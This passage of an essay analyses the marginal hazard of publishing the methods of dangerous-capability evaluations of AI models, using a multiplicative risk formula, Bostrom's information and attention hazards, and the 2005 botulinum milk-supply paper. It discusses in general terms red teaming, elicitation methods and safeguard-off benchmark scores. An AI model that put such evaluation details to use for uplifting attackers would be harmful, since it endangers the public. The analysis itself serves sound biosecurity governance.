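# Judging the marginal hazard of disclosing a safety evaluation's methods

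## What a safety evaluation discloses and who decides

A safety evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do or how it behaves, and the people who run one usually publish some account of their methods. When the evaluation tests whether a system can help with biological weapons or cyber attacks, that account might itself help an attacker. The marginal hazard of disclosing the methods is the extra harm expected from publishing the account rather than withholding it. Whoever decides how much to publish is estimating this harm, even if only implicitly.

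Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can help with serious harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these evaluations, calls them a key component of AI companies' safety policies, companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies publish the results in model reports, often called system cards, released alongside new models. Government institutes and independent testing organisations also publish results.

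Until recently, AI models gave attackers little help, so a description of how to test them gave little either. According to *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* (The Indian Express, September 2026), Anthropic has said that tests in 2025 showed its Claude models of that time could give no real help with dangerous biological research, and that its newer models needed tighter rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" on the company's scale for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the scale's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can use the right tools and access to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways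 to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The same advice on getting the best out of a model is more useful to an attacker once the model can help.

### Three ways to test a model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts biological evaluations into three main designs. The simplest is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that is usually marked by machine. Every model gets the same items, so evaluators can compare scores. For example, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that the OpenAI model scored about 61% on a virology benchmark with its filters for biological requests switched off, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The score excludes questions the model refused to answer, and a member of the public using the released product, with its safeguards on, would not get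 the same help.

In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and change their approach as the model responds. The Forum distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking by this interaction and by its purpose, which is to test whether safeguards hold up against hostile use and to look for risks that nobody had listed in advance. Red-team notes are therefore more likely than a benchmark score to contain a specific weakness in a specific model, which is what evaluators least want to publish.

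A controlled uplift trial measures uplift, the gain in a person's chance of completing a task when they have an AI system. Researchers assign participants, typically at random, to attempt the task either with the AI or with existing tools such as internet search, and then compare the groups. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines *harmful* uplift as the marginal advantage that a determined user gains from a model relative to the open documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. Marginal hazard is based on the same comparison, with the published description of an evaluation's methods in place of the model.

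Trials come closest to the event people fear, but they are the hardest to run. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a benchmark of whether models refuse hazardous biology questions, describes uplift studies as too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests of the model alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who run or publish a study of AI help with weapons development also risk inadvertently breaching national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Many of them use harmless stand-ins instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. This makes disclosure easier because a report can print the harmless task in full, but it is unclear how far the result applies to the dangerous one.

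There is also a gap between planning an attack and carrying it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that earlier studies generally tested whether AI helped someone write an attack scenario or protocol, and that executing such a plan in a laboratory is far harder, especially for people without the relevant expertise. NTI (2026), a security non-profit that convenes evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, says that none of these evaluation designs directly measures biological risk.

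### What a method description contains

A method description is everything in a report about how the evaluators ran the test. The STREAM checklist for benchmark reports includes the threat model, the number and type of questions, the grading, the human baseline and the interpretation of the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, covers much of the same ground for all three designs and sorts the parts by how widely evaluators should share them. The table below lists the main parts and what two kinds of reader might take from each. The right-hand column gives a worst case, and most published reports fall far short of it.

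| Part of the description | What a reader checking the result learns | What a reader seeking to do harm might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model: the attacker and the step of an attack that the test concerns | Whether the test bears on the danger that the report claims to address | Which routes to harm specialists take most seriously |
| Tasks: the questions or exercises | Whether they are relevant and hard enough | Which obstacles an attacker has to get past |
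| Answers: the reference solutions | Whether the marking key is correct | How to get past those obstacles, if the tasks use real hazardous material |
| Model tested, and the safeguards active during the test | Whether the public uses the same version | Which model is most useful or least protected |
| Elicitation: prompting, tools or further training used to draw out the model's full ability | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak effort | How to get more from the model than an ordinary user does |
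| Participants: their number, training and recruitment | Whom the human baseline represents | How little training a person needs |
| Scoring: the rubric and the graders | Whether different graders would reach the same mark | What separates a working result from a failed one |
| Analysis: statistics, comparisons and limitations | How much confidence the result deserves | Where the model's help made the most difference |

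Some parts of an evaluation are much more hazardous to disclose than others. An attacker could probably do little with the number of questions, the margins of error or the rate at which graders agreed, and such items make up a good part of the STREAM checklist. Answers and elicitation methods could be more useful to an attacker. The findings can also change how sensitive a part is. For example, the Forum recommends that reports name the models tested, except when the result exposes a weakness that could significantly increase the biological risk.

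A report can disclose much about a safety evaluation without releasing the test itself. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an internal evaluation that uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. According to the description, the model reads the experimental context and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Readers can tell from this that the sample is small and that the task concerns scientific judgement more than weapons, but outsiders could not rerun the test.

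Hazard is only one reason for holding material back. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department, also advises evaluators to keep part of a test set private because published questions can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. These can be good reasons, but they are not evidence that publication would be dangerous. A report that withholds a dataset should state its reason, since readers will otherwise tend to assume the most respectable one.

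### What disclosure is for

Readers need the method to know what a result means. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better, but a reader who sees only the two scores would not know that. Details of the test matter as much as the statistics. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice benchmark into an open-ended one for its o3 model report, a sensible change that outsiders can follow only if the company documents it well. Disclosure also lets other evaluators repeat a test, or at least borrow its method, although even a very detailed report may not allow full replication when the model or the questions are private. It also opens the work to criticism from people with no stake in the product. In *What do model reports say about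 their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Tom Reed and two co-authors argue that a wider pool of reviewers could find improvements that developers miss. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, for example, criticizes existing uplift studies for small samples and missing control groups, which critics can do only when they know how the developers ran their studies. Governments rely on the same evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little, so a badly reported evaluation can itself do harm.

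### Information hazards and attention hazards

The opposing concern is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition applies regardless of the publisher's intentions. It covers both specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and general ideas, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed in copying it.

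A disclosure can create an attention hazard even when every fact in it is already public. Bostrom reasons that attackers have countless ways to do harm and that finding the most effective one is a large search problem, so anyone who points to a few especially potent options shortens the search. Defenders are particularly likely to do this because they spend their time working out where they are most vulnerable. Prior publication may therefore be a strong defence of a disclosure, but it is not a complete one.

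Withholding information has hazards too, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A conspicuous gap in an evaluation report can draw attention in the same way. Bostrom did not try to measure any of these effects or weigh them against the benefits of information. His paper supplies the categories, and people who use its vocabulary to justify withholding something still have to show that the risk is large.

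Evaluators have begun to apply the terms to their own work. The impact statement of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes the paper as a potential attention hazard because it shows that AI models can enable people with limited training to perform at or above expert level. The researchers published it anyway, arguing that concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to design safeguards, and they cited the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in support. This argument justifies publication only if the paper helps defenders more than attackers, which is plausible here but difficult to check.

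Evaluators can also treat the two hazards separately. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had disrupted five cases of biological misuse. It described the general subject of each but withheld the institutions, countries and specific techniques. Leaving out the techniques addresses the hazard of giving instructions, but does much less about the hazard of drawing attention, since readers still learn what kinds of work other people had tried.

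### Who makes the judgement

AI evaluators, the people closest to the material, include the developers' own staff, outside testers such as SecureBio, government institutes and academic researchers. They normally review their own work, judging whether the test was sound, what it implies for the release of a model, and how much of it to report. They often work fast. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Some evaluators require a second review. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, states on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page that it publishes material on AI and biological threats only after domain experts have reviewed it. But a developer that reports on its own product has an interest in what readers see, which is why ISED asks evaluators to declare their relationship with the company whose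 system they test.

Scientific journals normally review finished manuscripts. Editors and outside referees judge whether the work is correct and important enough to publish, and they consider security for only a small minority of papers. By then the experiment is over and at least the authors know the result, so the journal can only decide whether to change the wording, omit material or reject the paper. Many AI evaluations never reach a journal. McCaslin and colleagues observe that developers often present their model reports in the style of scientific preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and a reader could easily assume the reports have had scrutiny that they have not.

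Biosecurity reviewers sit on committees at universities and funding bodies, or on boards that advise governments. They normally review life-science research, often before it begins, and ask whether an experiment could produce a dangerous organism or knowledge that others could misuse. In 2012, US policy gave such work a formal category, dual-use research of concern. Of the three groups, biosecurity reviewers have worked on the biological side of the question the longest. However, their procedures were developed for laboratories and pathogens, rather than for sets of questions put to a chatbot.

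No settled rule determines which of these groups has the final say over an evaluation report, and in practice the decision often falls to whoever ran the test or owns the model. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information could become a "cover for selective opacity" if there is no procedure for deciding who may invoke it. It proposes that a committee sign a written threat model for each restriction and record the restriction in a public log.

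The marginal hazard of a disclosure depends on what it would let a given reader do that the same reader could not have done, or would not have thought of doing, without it. How alarming the subject seems is a poor guide to this hazard, whoever makes the decision. Reporting that a model outscored experts on a virology test changes little beyond drawing attention to the result if the test and the score are already public. A description of the software settings that let a mediocre model finish tasks it used to fail could give an attacker something new, even if it never mentions a pathogen.

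## Marginal hazard as a calculation

Marginal hazard is the gap between two forecasts of harm, one with the disclosure and one without it, and risk analysts normally build such forecasts by multiplication. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply how often attackers start an attack, the chance that it runs through to the end, and the harm it then does. They compare the result with a baseline in which attackers have little or no help from AI. The same approach works for a disclosure if the baseline is a world in which the evaluators kept the description to themselves:

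**H = Σ N × a × (p − q) × L × T**

H is the marginal hazard. The sum (Σ) runs over types of actor, because a curious amateur and a state laboratory differ on nearly every term. For each type:

- N is the number of actors who might want to do this kind of harm.
- a is the chance that one of them tries in a given year.
- p is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the evaluators publish, and q is the chance that it succeeds if they do not.
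- L is the loss from one success, in lives or money.
- T is the number of years for which the information would otherwise have stayed out of the actor's reach. If the other terms change during that time, the calculation has to go year by year.

Four criteria help estimate these terms: whether the information is already available, how usable it is, who could act on it, and how the hazard changes with time. Availability mostly determines q, since an actor who can find the same material elsewhere does about as well without the report. Usability determines how far p rises above q. Who could act affects N and a, and also p and q, because skill affects the chance of success with or without help. How the hazard changes with time determines T. None of the four helps much in estimating L, which has to come from the threat model.

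An assessor can easily count availability twice in the formula. If the information is already public, p equals q, or equivalently T is zero. Lowering both p − q and T because the material is "partly out there" discounts for the same fact twice.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people would like to carry out a certain attack and that 1% of them try each year, which makes 10 attempts. An attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time without the disclosure and 0.2% of the time with it, so the disclosure adds 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 successes a year. If each success kills 100 people and the attackers would have found the information on their own after five years, the marginal hazard is 0.01 × 100 × 5 = 5 expected deaths.

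The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Extra successes a year | Expected deaths over the period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 5 |
| 2,000 actors instead of 1,000 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 2% try each year instead of 1% | 0.02 | 10 |
| Success rises from 1% to 2% | 0.1 | 50 |
| Success rises from 5% to 5.1% | 0.01 | 5 |
| Success is 0.2% with or without the disclosure | 0 | 0 |
| Attackers would have found the information after six months | 0.01 | 0.5 |
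| A success kills 100,000 people | 0.01 | 5,000 |

Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the marginal hazard, so a term's importance in practice depends on how much it could plausibly vary. The estimated number of actors might be wrong by a factor of ten, whereas the loss can differ by a factor of a thousand between a contained attack and an epidemic. The difference p − q can be zero, which makes the marginal hazard zero however large the loss. Evaluators also have the most control over this difference, because they decide what goes into the report.

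The table also shows why it means little to say that a disclosure "doubles the chance of success". A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 1% to 2% both double the chance, but the second does ten times as much harm.

An average can also hide which actors a disclosure helps. Suppose that 890 of the 1,000 actors could not use the description, that 10 are experts who succeed half the time with or without it, and that for the remaining 100 it raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1.1%. The answer is still 0.01 extra successes a year, but all of it comes from a tenth of the actors. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use the term "Goldilocks zone" for this middle group, who are capable enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. The zone differs between parts of a publication. Working code mostly helps people with less skill,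 since experts could rebuild it from the paper, while a deep insight may help even strong teams.

The example so far assumes that publishing does not change the number of attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* makes the same assumption. Its 2025 model of the help an AI assistant gives attackers fixes the number of attempts a year and compares their chance of success with and without the assistant. An attention hazard breaks this assumption. To allow for it, a × (p − q) becomes (b × p) − (a × q), where b is the chance of trying after the disclosure. If a report contains no usable instructions but raises the share who try from 1% to 1.5%, successes go from 0.01 to 0.015 a year. That increase is half the effect of the original disclosure.

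Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report two precedents for this in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. They say that Japan took the Geneva Protocol's public repudiation of biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought them useful, and began to develop its own, and that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

### What defenders gain

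Defenders read the same reports as attackers, so the net harm to security from publishing is H minus the harm defenders prevent because they have the description. Shevlane and Dafoe's paper is mainly about this balance. For both attackers and defenders, they ask whether the group would have learned the information anyway and whether it can use it. They also ask how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

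These questions explain why computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find after warning the software's maker. A patch often takes only weeks to write, fixes the flaw completely, and reaches users through automatic updates. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Uranium enrichment in the 1960s is a more extreme case, since knowing how to design a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker against nuclear attack.

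Suppose that, in the invented example, disclosure also leads to a safeguard that stops nine out of ten otherwise successful attacks, and that defenders would not have thought of it themselves within the five years. The safeguard works against everyone, including attackers who never read the report, so it cuts successful attacks from 0.02 to 0.002 a year, well below the 0.01 expected without publication. If it takes two years to spread, publishing adds 0.02 successful attacks in that time and prevents 0.024 over the next three years, a slight net benefit. If it takes three years, publishing adds 0.03 and prevents only 0.016. Whether publishing helps therefore depends on how quickly the safeguard spreads, even though the report raises the yearly rate of successful attacks by the same amount in both cases until then.

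Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They had in mind threats like cloned voices on the telephone, where the "vulnerability" is that people trust a familiar voice. An evaluation report is somewhat different. It may describe a weakness in one model, which the developer can fix centrally if the model runs on the developer's own servers. If anyone can download the model, the fix will not reach existing copies, and the case looks more like the locks. A report may also give other developers a test to run on their own systems, a defensive benefit with no close equivalent in voice cloning.

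Their framework deliberately covers only security, so the other uses of disclosure, such as letting readers check a company's claims, have to be weighed separately.

### The same judgement without numbers

Most people who assess disclosures do not write down a formula, but some use checklists that consider much of the same information. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) contains one for AI models whose weights, the trained parameters, anyone can download. It has six steps: (1) identify the threat and the likely attackers, (2) describe the risk that exists without open models, (3) describe the existing defences, (4) look for evidence of extra risk, (5) judge how easily society could defend against it, and (6) state the uncertainties and assumptions. The second and third steps amount to an estimate of q. The fourth is about p − q, and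 the fifth is about the defenders' gain.

They then applied the checklist to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies were not necessarily wrong, but they did not by themselves show an increase in risk. The studies had also covered different steps under different assumptions, which helps explain why the debate had been so contentious. For example, two people can disagree about whether a model is dangerous when one has looked only at the threat and the other only at the existing defences.

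Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions in their two worked cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models as well. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent, because open models made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and good defences seemed hard to find. The cybersecurity judgment dates from early 2024 and explicitly assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have since become much better at cybersecurity tasks, so that judgment needs redoing, though the steps still apply.

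The size of the margin also depends on the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues point out that one can measure an open model against existing tools or against a closed release of the same model. An evaluator has a similar choice. A full report may add a lot of hazard compared with no report but very little compared with a version that leaves out the prompts, and the evaluator is often choosing between those two versions.

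Lewis and colleagues offer rules of thumb from biosecurity. A piece of information is highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that is already widely available. It is less hazardous when many other necessary pieces are still unknown, and the piece that is hardest to discover matters most. Information is especially valuable to an attacker when it substitutes for something the attacker lacks, such as money or skill. They also advise reviewers to consider how hazardous the information will become as techniques get cheaper.

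Their cases show how much L can matter. They think the worst plausible outcome of a newly reported botulinum toxin was a weapon of terror, whereas the worst outcome of a 2001 experiment on mousepox, a relative of smallpox, was a threat to civilisation. Reasons that are enough to justify disclosure in the first case may not be enough in the second.

The botulinum case also shows that withholding can go wrong. In 2013, researchers reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralise a new type of the toxin, so they withheld its genetic sequence. This limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Lewis and colleagues take this as evidence that excessive caution can get in the way of finding out how large a risk is. In the formula, the estimate of L was too high, and withholding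 the sequence made it harder to correct.

### Whether anyone can estimate the inputs

One objection to the formula is that nobody knows the numbers, and there is some evidence for this. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each term for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop, and then gave a second set. They disagreed far more about quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage) than about probabilities, although this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed one. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having ignored the baseline. The team recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions.

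Marginal hazard is probably harder to calculate in biology. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience described a review of a paper on gaps in the screening of DNA orders, in which reviewers' opinions of the hazard tended to reflect their own tolerance for risk. No one could settle the question by making the proteins and testing whether they worked as weapons.

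I think the complaint is right about the absolute size of H but much weaker about comparisons. Suppose an evaluator is choosing between a full report, which raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a shortened one, which raises it to 0.12%. If the number of attackers, how often they try, and how much damage they do are the same for both versions, the shortened report removes 80% of the marginal hazard, whatever those values are. The cybersecurity experts disagreed most about these quantities. The comparison can't establish whether the remaining 20% is acceptable, but it may be enough to choose between two drafts.

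Writing the numbers down also shows people where they disagree. Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology paper that a prediction of "significant" harm is very hard to falsify, while a prediction of a tenfold increase can be shown to be wrong. The estimates can rest on more than intuition. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used historical cases, expert judgement and the record of comparable events to turn test results into estimates of bioterrorism risk.

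Replacing the numbers with scores does not avoid the difficulty. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, has research teams rate the likelihood and consequence of harm from their own work on a scale of one to five and look up the result in a grid, for the organisation's leadership to review. Atanda and colleagues warn that such a grid can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box, although the expected harm differs by a factor of a hundred. For unlikely but grave events they suggest calculating the expected value directly, which again requires the formula.

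Uncertainty can raise the estimated hazard. If a reviewer thinks a disclosure is equally likely to raise the chance of success by 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percentage point, the expected rise is 0.37 points, nearly four times the middle guess. This is one reason to agree with Lewis and colleagues that uncertainty about a hazard usually calls for caution. But the benefits of a disclosure can be just as uncertain, and a reviewer who averages over the possible values of one and uses the middle guess for the other will get a biased answer.

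### Many small margins

Another objection is that evaluators using a marginal calculation can approve each disclosure in a series that is dangerous as a whole. Suppose thirty evaluators each publish a description that adds 0.01 successes a year, which each considers acceptable. Together they add 0.3 a year, or about one success every three years, even though each evaluator followed their own rule. This assumes that the effects add up, but findings that are harmless separately can sometimes do more in combination.

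When several teams have the same finding, each can reason that another team will publish it soon, so T is close to zero and its own disclosure does almost no harm. If they all reason this way, the information comes out early, and none of them has counted the harm this does.

Shevlane and Dafoe's answer is that researchers should disregard publication by others and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" In the formula, T should then reflect how soon attackers would discover the information themselves or get it from one another, not how soon another researcher would publish it. The thirty evaluators would weigh the total of 0.3 against the total benefit of thirty reports.

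This rule seems right for a journal, a conference or a group of companies, because their decisions cover many papers. It is less clearly right for a single evaluator whose colleagues ignore it. That evaluator may withhold a useful report and prevent nothing, because the same material appears elsewhere a month later. The rule works best when those who follow it can expect others to do the same, which is a reason to settle such questions jointly. It also gives no reason to ignore what is already public, since no decision made now can change that.

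### Disclosure cannot be undone

Speakers at the National Academies workshop repeatedly noted that a withheld report can still be published later, but publication cannot be undone. One of them, Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University, added that later developments can make information high-risk even if it was low-risk when released. A calculation that compares publishing now with never publishing leaves out the option of publishing later.

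Suppose a report has a benefit of 12 units and a 10% chance of causing 100 units of harm. Publishing it now has an expected value of 12 − 10 = 2, so the simple calculation favours publishing. Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 10 but reveal whether the report is harmful. The evaluator would then publish only if the report is harmless, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting is therefore worth 7 units more than publishing now, even though publishing now is better than never publishing.

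The gain comes entirely from what the evaluator learns. If the evaluator learns nothing during the year, they face the same gamble with a smaller benefit, and the value falls from 2 to 0. A delay is easiest to defend when a specific event is due during it, such as an outside review or a test of whether a safeguard works. An evaluator who cannot say what they expect to learn from a delay has a weak case on these grounds, though a delay might still give defenders time to prepare.

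Waiting to publish also does harm that is hard to reverse. If a company releases a model while the evidence about its risks is still private, the public and regulators lose the chance to act on that evidence at the time, and publishing it later will not restore that chance.

Releasing a report in stages can capture part of the value of both publishing and withholding it. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press suggested at the workshop that researchers can release something first, then decide step by step how much more to reveal. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory replied that this does not work for everything. With a biological design tool, for example, people either have access or they do not, and once anyone has it the developer has lost control. Evaluation reports are easier to divide. An evaluator can publish the sample size, scoring and statistics immediately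 and decide about the prompts and reference answers later, once there is more evidence about what they would add.

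## Whether the information is already available

The first criterion is counterfactual availability, or how easily an attacker could get the same information if the evaluators withheld it. A reviewer can check this fairly directly by searching.

### The search test

A reviewer should first split the description into separate claims, because almost every topic is public in some form. A report on an uplift trial might contain a list of tasks, a prompt that improved the model's answers, and the finding that most novices failed at a particular stage. Each claim needs its own search. If the report shows that several known facts matter together, the reviewer also has to look for an earlier source that combined them.

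The reviewer should look beyond an ordinary web search, because attackers may also search journal archives, theses, patents, code repositories and forums, or ask an AI model. The reviewer should leave out anything the attacker could not reach, such as a company's internal files or a conversation between specialists at a conference.

The result of a search also depends on who does it. A reviewer who has read the report knows the right terms and may find a match in a minute. A fairer test is to give the goal, but not the report, to someone with about as much training as the attacker in question, with a time limit of, say, two days. Some uplift trials measure something similar with a control group that has only the internet. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a determined attacker might keep looking for months.

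A source counts as a match if it would help the attacker about as much as the report. A blog post advising people to give a model more tools does not match a report that names the combination that worked and gives the gain from each tool. A correct figure among ten wrong ones is not a match either, unless the searcher can tell which is correct. Evaluators guard their marking keys partly for this reason, since a key separates right answers from wrong ones even when all the answers are online.

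Information can count as already available if an available substitute does the same job. At the workshop covered in the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025), Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology said that withholding some of a biological AI model's data when releasing the model was unlikely to stop a malicious actor, who could retrain it on different data, and would make it less useful for legitimate work. In the National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025), Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that tools that do not use AI can perform comparably on certain tasks and could serve as controls when evaluators test AI models. A reviewer who looks only for identical information will miss such substitutes and overestimate the hazard.

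If the search finds nothing, the reviewer still has to estimate how many people have worked the information out without publishing it. Nonlinear, a project incubator, lists some clues in its notes on information hazards: how much specialised knowledge the discovery took, how counterintuitive it was, and what incentive others have to develop and share it. Whatever the result, recording the search terms, the sources, the date and the time spent lets someone else repeat the search.

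### Three meanings of "already public"

People who say that information is already public may mean that it exists somewhere, that the relevant actor could find it, or that someone has already assembled the pieces. Only the last two help much in estimating q, the chance of success without the disclosure.

Information can exist for decades without being easy to reach. In a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons at the University of Maryland, describes documents that US and allied forces captured at an al-Qaeda site in Afghanistan in 2001. Among them were photocopied journal papers, some from 1965, that a senior member of the group had requested and obtained through a scientist at a Pakistani government facility, although any good library could have supplied them.

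Information can also be easy to find but useless. Leitenberg judged nearly all the instructions on the internet for making botulinum toxin to be useless. He did find one good manual, compiled from several scientific papers. It was public in all three senses, but he argued that it was no use to anyone without a trained scientist's equipment, skill and experience, and that a trained scientist would not need it. If he is right, the manual's availability shows that another document of the same kind would add little, but not that a document supplying the missing skill would be harmless.

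A report can increase the hazard by collecting facts that are each probably available already. Suppose an attacker needs five facts and has an 80% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A report that lists all five raises it to 100%. A reviewer who checked the facts one at a time would find each one probably available and might conclude that the report added almost nothing.

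### A toxin in the milk supply

The best-known dispute over this question concerned a 2005 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in which Lawrence Wein of Stanford's business school and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, modelled a terrorist attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. They estimated that about 568,000 people would drink contaminated milk. *One Study, Two Paths*, a retrospective on dual-use research, counts the paper among the most contentious in the field's history. Rigoglioso (2005), in an article for the business school, reports that Wein wanted the government to make its voluntary security guidelines mandatory and require a rapid test of each truckload, which he thought would add about one cent to the price of a half-gallon.

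Wein showed the work to federal officials and dairy representatives in the autumn of 2004. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*) that when the officials did not follow up, he assumed they had decided everything in it was already public.

PNAS planned to publish the paper in late May 2005. On 27 May Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, wrote to Bruce Alberts, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, asking him not to publish it. Simonson called the paper a "road map for terrorists" and objected to its detailed information on weak points in the supply chain. The journal agreed to a delay, but journalists already had advance copies. On 30 May Wein described his conclusions in the *New York Times*. He also mentioned that a manual for making the toxin was online, a detail that Leitenberg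 notes was not in the PNAS paper. The delay therefore held back the full model, while the *Times* published the idea to a much larger readership.

The Academy then considered what a terrorist could learn from the paper. In the accompanying editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply*, Alberts (2005) named three critical pieces of information: the lethal dose, the toxin's sensitivity to heat, and the size of the containers in which processors pool milk. He wrote that all three were available through "a simple Google search".

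Alberts also argued that publication would make the country safer. He gave two reasons in the extract in Reason's *Bioterrorism*. Scientists nobody could identify in advance might improve the defences, for example by inventing a better test for the toxin in milk. And if only government contractors did such analyses, in secret, state governments and the public would be poorly informed and the federal government might badly misjudge the danger. He said that the circulating copies had already prompted other scientists to prepare challenges to some of the conclusions.

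PNAS published the paper online on 28 June with no substantive changes. According to Check (2005), in *Bioterror paper gets online*, the journal had given it the special security review that it and many other journals promised in 2003. The health department still objected, but a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that it could not block the release because the data were not classified.

Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association, who criticized the decision in the same Institute of Medicine volume, rejected the argument that terrorists already knew everything in the paper. He thought it overlooked copycats and disturbed people who would never have had the idea themselves. His evidence was mostly press speculation about carjackings and school shootings, and a criminologist he quotes says the relationship between media coverage and copycat crime is unknown. He may still be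 right, because checking whether facts are already public doesn't show whether publishing them again would draw dangerous people's attention to them.

Leitenberg thought Wein and Liu's paper greatly exaggerated the danger. They acknowledged that three of their inputs were each uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Leitenberg put the combined uncertainty at nine orders of magnitude, so the true toll might be zero. That figure assumes that all three inputs are wrong in the same direction by the full amount, which seems unlikely, but his broader complaint is strong. The reviewers let Wein and Liu assume that a terrorist could make the toxin in quantity, when the evidence suggested that even professionals would find it hard.

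I think Alberts's search answered only part of the government's objection. It showed that the separate facts were available, but Simonson's complaint was that the paper assembled them into a road map. If a search could turn up everything in the paper, defenders could have found it too, and if the paper helped them by putting the facts together, it gave attackers the same help. Lewis and colleagues recommend asking how much new information would help both good and bad actors, and answering that here would have required explaining why the assembled facts helped defenders more. Alberts's arguments about better tests and better-informed state governments partly explain this. Leitenberg's criticism that the dairy industry had already strengthened pasteurisation, making the weakness smaller than the model implied, also helps.

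A writer for *Reason* also tried the test by typing "botulinum" into Google. The top result was a medical journal article about the toxin as an airborne weapon. This confirmed that the toxin was notorious, but the article described a different kind of attack from the one in the paper about milk.

By the end of June the Academy's decision probably mattered less than either side claimed, because the idea had already spread through the press and seminars. A reviewer could have done more good by running the search test the previous autumn, before the first copies went out. No such attack is known to have followed, but this is weak evidence that the Academy was right, because such attacks were already rare. Leitenberg counted only two deliberate contaminations of the US food supply with a pathogen or toxin since 1945.

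Elisa Harris, a policy analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check that the episode showed journals needed real guidelines for assessing biosecurity risks.

### What experts assume that others know

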